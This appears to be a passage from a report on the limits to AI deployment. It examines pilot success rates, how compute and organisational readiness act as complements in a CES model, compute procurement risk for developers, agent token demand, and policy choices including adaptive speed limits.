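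The report gives separate figures for general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and for tools built or bought for a particular task. The last column of the table shows the number of successes divided by the number of pilots.

| Type of tool | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Reached successful use | Successes per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
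| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The widely quoted 95% covers every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row. Most of those organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool, and 40% had not looked into one. Among organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, which is still a low rate but five times the one in the headlines. Four in five chatbot pilots succeeded.

The sample can't support a precise figure. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents about three of them. Even if they had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 16%. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day could fail. Critics, including the research firm Futuriom, thought the evidence too weak for such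 a sweeping claim and pointed out that the report favours the kind of agent technology NANDA works on.

The report's explanation for the failures is more useful than its percentage. Executives complained that the tools didn't remember corrections or adapt to how the firm worked, and the report ranks this above infrastructure, regulation and talent as a cause. Patel makes the same complaint about his own AI tools, so the report supports the reliability argument at least as much as the argument about slow organisations, for which people usually cite it. Some of its evidence also points to organisations. Tools bought from outside suppliers succeeded about twice as often as those that firms built themselves. Only about 40% of the companies had paid for a chatbot subscription, but staff at more than 90% regularly used personal accounts for work.

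The pilots are also old, and models have improved greatly since early 2025. Nobody has repeated the exercise with current agents and a proper sample, so the 95% figure shouldn't be used to describe AI projects in late 2026.

A study of non-profits also found personal use of AI that had not become organisational practice. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI specialists and managers at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations in spring 2025. Staff used AI to write and to analyse data, but pilots of uses closer to the organisations' missions rarely became routine. The interviewees blamed scattered data, a lack of in-house experts, inertia, ethical problems and dependence on suppliers.

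Eleven of the 15 interviewees worked on the environment, and the researchers found all 15 through their own professional networks. The researchers also asked directly whether ethical concerns obstructed AI, which probably made people more likely to mention ethics. The study can't show how common any of these obstacles is, but it separates organisations that lack the capacity to use AI from those that have decided against a particular use. An aid agency that needs both sides in a war to see it as neutral may refuse to put refugees' data into a foreign company's model, however accurate the model is. Neither cheaper chips nor staff training would change that decision. The agency might accept a system it controlled itself, and the interviewees named such control as one of their conditions for using AI more widely.

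## How the limits act on one another

On one view, compute and society's readiness for AI are complements. A new data centre adds a lot to deployment when people have plenty of work ready for AI, and very little when they don't. People who argue about whether chips or organisations limit AI more usually assume that the answer must be one or the other, but on this view the question is often badly posed.

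### Output from two complements

Let C stand for compute and S for readiness, meaning the amount of work that organisations, laws and the public are prepared to let AI do. (Better models would also raise S, because people can hand more work to a system that makes fewer mistakes.) Economists often describe output from two such inputs, with equal weights, as

Y = (½ C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ S^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

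The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other at all and output equals the smaller of the two, as with the insurer's limits. Anywhere below one, a fixed amount of one input puts a ceiling on output, however much there is of the other. When σ is ½, the formula reduces to

Y = 2CS ÷ (C + S).

If compute and readiness both start at 1, output is 1. Raising compute to 10 raises output only to 1.82 (20 ÷ 11), and no amount of compute could raise it above 2 while readiness stays at 1. With compute at 10, another 1% of compute adds about 0.09% to output, while another 1% of readiness adds about 0.91%, ten times as much. Readiness is more valuable here only because compute has grown. If readiness then rose to 100, output would reach 18.2, and 1% more compute would add ten times as much to output as 1% more readiness.

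This doesn't settle where to spend money, because 1% more readiness might cost far more than 1% more compute. A company that could buy both freely would spend more on whichever added more output per dollar, until both added the same amount. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the standard result that, at this balance, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Suppose an insurer at this balance spends $1 million on compute and $9 million on readiness, meaning training, redesign and checking. Another 1% of readiness would add nine times as much output as another 1% of compute, but would also cost nine times as much. One limit clearly matters more only if something, such as chip rationing or a legal ban, prevents the insurer from reaching this balance.

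### Weak links

Economists call the scarce parts of such a process weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

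Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, according to a summary of Jones's argument on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). If σ is ½, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.02), a gain of about 2%. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. With σ at ½, the same formula would double output, so Jones presumably assumed that inputs are stronger complements.

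Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for weak links in American economic history. They estimated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. If AI follows the same pattern, giving programmers ever more compute will achieve much less than extending AI to work it has hardly reached. The estimate is preliminary and depends on a history of automated tasks that the economists compiled with ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

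Cunningham and colleagues use a similar formula to model how AI might speed up AI research. Suppose a system relies on two algorithms and their computing costs add up, so that its overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

This is the formula for compute and readiness, apart from a constant. If AI can improve only the second algorithm, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from the first algorithm. The same happens when waiting times add up, as in the insurance claim that still took 19 days after AI had cut the assessment to minutes.

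Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that people have strong incentives to aim new inventions at the weakest link. If tenfold compute in the worked example also raises readiness by half, because AI connects old databases and drafts new procedures, output rises to 2.61 instead of 1.82. Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from past decades will hold for AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a growth model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

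### How strongly compute and readiness depend on each other

The results depend heavily on the assumption that σ is ½. The table shows the effect of raising compute from 1 to 10 while readiness stays at 1.

| σ | Output with compute at 10 | Ceiling on output | Value of 1% more readiness relative to 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 215 times |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 10 times |
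| 0.7 | 2.41 | 5.04 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 3.16 | None | Equal |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 in their model. They cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour, which they treat as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce that fall, because the price of an abundant complement drops faster than its quantity rises.

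None of these figures measures how well compute can replace a hospital's permission or a manager's redesign of work. Studies of firms suggest that compute and organisational change are complements. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with those that had not. The buyers were larger and spent relatively more on research and on selling and administration, which the study treats as a sign of earlier investment in organisation. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms that adopted remote work then invested in technical skills and coordination, which made generative AI easier to introduce. But rich, well-run firms may simply buy more of everything, and neither study estimates σ.

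### How doubts about adoption reduce orders for compute

Compute and readiness also change each other over time. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the effects along it. Suppose a 10% fall in adoption leads developers to order 5% less compute, and a 10% fall in compute later lowers adoption by 4%. The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so an initial 10% fall in adoption eventually becomes

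10% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%.

A loop of that strength makes a slowdown somewhat worse, whereas one with a strength of 1 or more would keep feeding itself.

Developers have to order compute long before they know how quickly customers will adopt AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in the February 2026 interview with Patel why this made him cautious. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from about $10 billion, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would have in 2027.

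Amodei said that if Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, and revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill, and if the expected growth came a year late, revenue would cover only a tenth. Because ordering too much can bankrupt a developer, while ordering too little loses it some sales, Amodei planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

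Demand then outpaced even tenfold growth. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. By May, the company had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. Doubts about how fast customers would adopt AI had probably contributed to a shortage of chips to serve them.

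Caution about spending can't explain the whole shortage. Amodei said that nobody could have filled the very largest orders anyway, and other companies were spending freely. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports capital spending plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent) and up to $135 billion at Meta. These companies have large older businesses that can absorb the losses from a mistake, so the fear of bankruptcy probably restrains young developers more.

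Developers can also meet a rise in demand by moving compute from research to customers. In a simplified example, Amodei imagined a company that pays $100 billion for compute, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and uses the other half for research. If demand rises by a third, the company can meet it by moving about $17 billion of compute out of research. The shortage of compute then slows work on the next model before it affects people using the current one.

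Adoption that stayed below expectations would do more damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut investment in compute if it fails to produce revenue, which would also make models improve more slowly.

### How scarce compute discourages firms from redesigning work

A firm that rebuilds a process around AI depends on a supply of tokens for years. Suppose the redesign costs $2 million and saves $1.2 million of staff time a year, while the tokens cost $400,000 a year. The project saves a net $800,000 a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. If the token bill doubles, that takes five years. A usage cap could be worse, because the firm may have to keep enough staff to take over when the supply runs out. A firm that only gives its staff a chatbot risks much less.

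*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of when firms should adopt AI, supports the general point that uncertainty delays commitment. In the model, firms benefit from running small trials if the lessons will still apply to the next generation of AI, and from holding off on designs that are hard to change. An outsider can't tell from a firm's many small pilots whether it is failing to commit or learning sensibly. Uncertain access to compute would be another reason to keep piloting.

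There is little direct evidence of this feedback. Verghese (2026), in *Is AI Compute Becoming the Next Bottleneck?*, argues that scarce compute affects how firms design AI systems and how quickly they can deploy them. The consultancy Deloitte describes organisations reconsidering where they run AI as their bills rise, but moving the work to other computers doesn't mean they have abandoned a redesign. In 2026, token prices fell even as chip rents rose, so caps were probably a bigger deterrent than prices.

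The shortage may have deterred some redesigns, but many existing users kept expanding their use of AI during its first months. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, found that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold. If total output was 1 at the start, these firms added about 3 of the 6 units of growth, or about half.

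### How wider permission can cause a chip shortage

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each use 20,000 tokens a day with a chatbot, for a total of 20 million. The firm then lets 50 of them run agents that work for hours without asking for approval, and each of those 50 uses 10 million tokens a day. Together they use 500 million, while the other 950 still use 19 million. The firm's total has risen 26-fold, although only one employee in 20 works differently. Meta's employees averaged more than 20 million tokens a day in the spring of 2026, so 10 million is not extreme.

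Permission limited the firm at first, and compute may limit it now. If many firms change their rules at about the same time, chip rents will rise even for companies that changed nothing. Chip rents rose roughly 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely causes were demand for coding and other agents and the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI bought to meet it. According to an OpenAI statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of the company's research compute used to run models for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. How much of this growth came from permission is unclear, because the agents were also getting better and cheaper.

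### How quickly each limit can loosen

The limits on AI deployment take very different lengths of time to change.

| What has to change | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A price or usage cap | Days to months | SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters in November 2026 |
| A company's policy on agents | Days to many months | Start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do |
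| A law or regulation | Weeks to years | The United States lifted its export controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but the EU's main high-risk duties will apply more than three years after it passed them |
| A data centre | One to two years, or longer with a slow grid connection | Getting a connection can take five to ten years in many places |
| A chip factory | At least two years | A wholly new generation of TSMC's chips takes five to seven years to develop and produce |
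| A profession | A decade or more | An American radiologist typically trains for nine years after college |

A profession changes slowly even after its schools have changed. If careers last 35 years and only new recruits learn to work with AI, less than 30% of the profession will have learned after ten years. Retraining people in mid-career is faster, but they may have to unlearn habits that served them well. Hardware delays can sometimes shrink too. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new equipment in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

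Demand for computing can change faster than supply, so shortages and gluts can alternate. A company can change an agent's default settings overnight, but a data centre to serve the extra demand takes at least a year to build. By the time it opens, the shortage may have ended, or other companies may have built data centres for the same customers.

They can also change which limit is tighter. Suppose readiness starts at 3 and compute at 1, then compute triples each year while readiness grows by half. With σ at ½, the results are:

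| Year | Compute | Readiness | Output | Effect of 1% more compute | Effect of 1% more readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.60% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 9 | 6.75 | 7.7 | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| 3 | 27 | 10.1 | 14.7 | 0.27% | 0.73% |

Compute and readiness both grow steadily, but compute is the tighter limit at first and readiness is tighter by year 2. The growth rate for readiness is invented. If readiness grew faster than compute, compute would remain the tighter limit. The tenfold annual growth in tokens suggests this may have happened among heavy users.

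### What each diagnosis would have governments do

Each explanation of what limits AI suggests a different policy, and each policy wastes something if the explanation is wrong.

| Diagnosis | What governments would do | Likely cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | Subsidise chip factories or buy compute | Idle chips lose most of their value within a few years |
| Too little power and too few sites | Reform permits and speed up grid connections | Residents lose influence over projects that nobody needed |
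| Unprepared organisations | Fund training and advice | Staff learn skills that they can't use or that soon go out of date |
| Agents without authority | Write standards for agents' identity and permissions | Early standards lock in a design that doesn't suit later agents |
| Uncertain liability | Settle in law who pays for mistakes | Firms deploy unreliable systems sooner, or give up safe ones |

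In the worked example with compute at 10 and readiness at 1, doubling compute raises output by 5%, whereas doubling readiness raises it by 83%. A government that misidentifies the limit in that case loses nearly all the benefit. Building too many data centres is probably the most expensive mistake. By the earlier estimate, idle capacity costs $9,000 per kilowatt per year, so one unused gigawatt would waste $9 billion a year. An unneeded training course costs far less, and the people who took it may still use what they learned.

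A government that can't tell which input is scarce can divide its effort. Suppose it is equally likely that compute is at 10 and readiness at 1, or the reverse. Doubling one of them at random raises output by either 5% or 83%, an average of 44%. Raising both by 41% raises output by 41% in either case. If the two options cost about the same, raising both lowers the average gain by only about three percentage points and avoids the risk of gaining just 5%.

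The best policy also depends on what others will do anyway. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, so a subsidy of a few billion dollars would change little and might mostly pay for projects that would have gone ahead without it. But companies can't change who is liable for an agent's mistakes or issue their own building permits. Governments may therefore do more good by easing a smaller limit that only they control than by spending more on the largest one.

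The order of reforms also matters. Standards that let thousands of firms use agents would increase demand for tokens within months, but the extra compute could take years to build. Permit reform takes time to affect supply, so a government that expects to make both reforms might start with permits.

If unreliable models are the main problem, most of these policies would achieve little, and a law that shielded firms from the cost of mistakes could do harm. Paying for independent tests would be more useful, since buyers could then see which jobs a model does well enough.

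### Why some delay may be worth keeping

Faster deployment can do more harm, because some faults take time to appear however many people use a system. Suppose an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to a fraudster, and victims take 30 days to notice. At 500 payments a day, about 1.5 payments will have gone to fraudsters before the first complaint arrives. At 50,000 a day, about 150 will have. Expanding slowly for the first month would have avoided nearly all of those losses.

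Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). Both reveal problems with a technology, but using it more widely may spread irreversible harm, and waiting postpones its benefits. In their model, a firm decides how fast to expand and may ignore part of the harm to everyone else. They show that the regulator's safest policy is an "adaptive speed limit", which means capping how far the firm can expand by a given date and changing the cap as evidence comes in.

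This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately learns, and for a wide range of interests it might have. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it is because it values the chance to learn more first, and in the model that caution never makes society worse off. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that delay gives people time to write laws and develop safeguards.

The result doesn't show how strict the cap should be, and it assumes that expansion is irreversible, which is truer of a stolen payment than of a change to software. A complete ban would also prevent anyone from learning by doing. A chip shortage is a crude substitute for such a cap, because it slows the uses people pay least for, and these aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A rule that limits large payments until an agent has a good record would slow only the risky work.

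Slow adoption by careful organisations may also do little to delay misuse. Jones points out that weak links hold back the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. Delay can also lead to deaths where AI is safer than the people it would replace. If the largely in-house study of Waymo's cars is right about how much safer they are than human drivers, a city that keeps driverless taxis out for another year will have some injuries it could have prevented.
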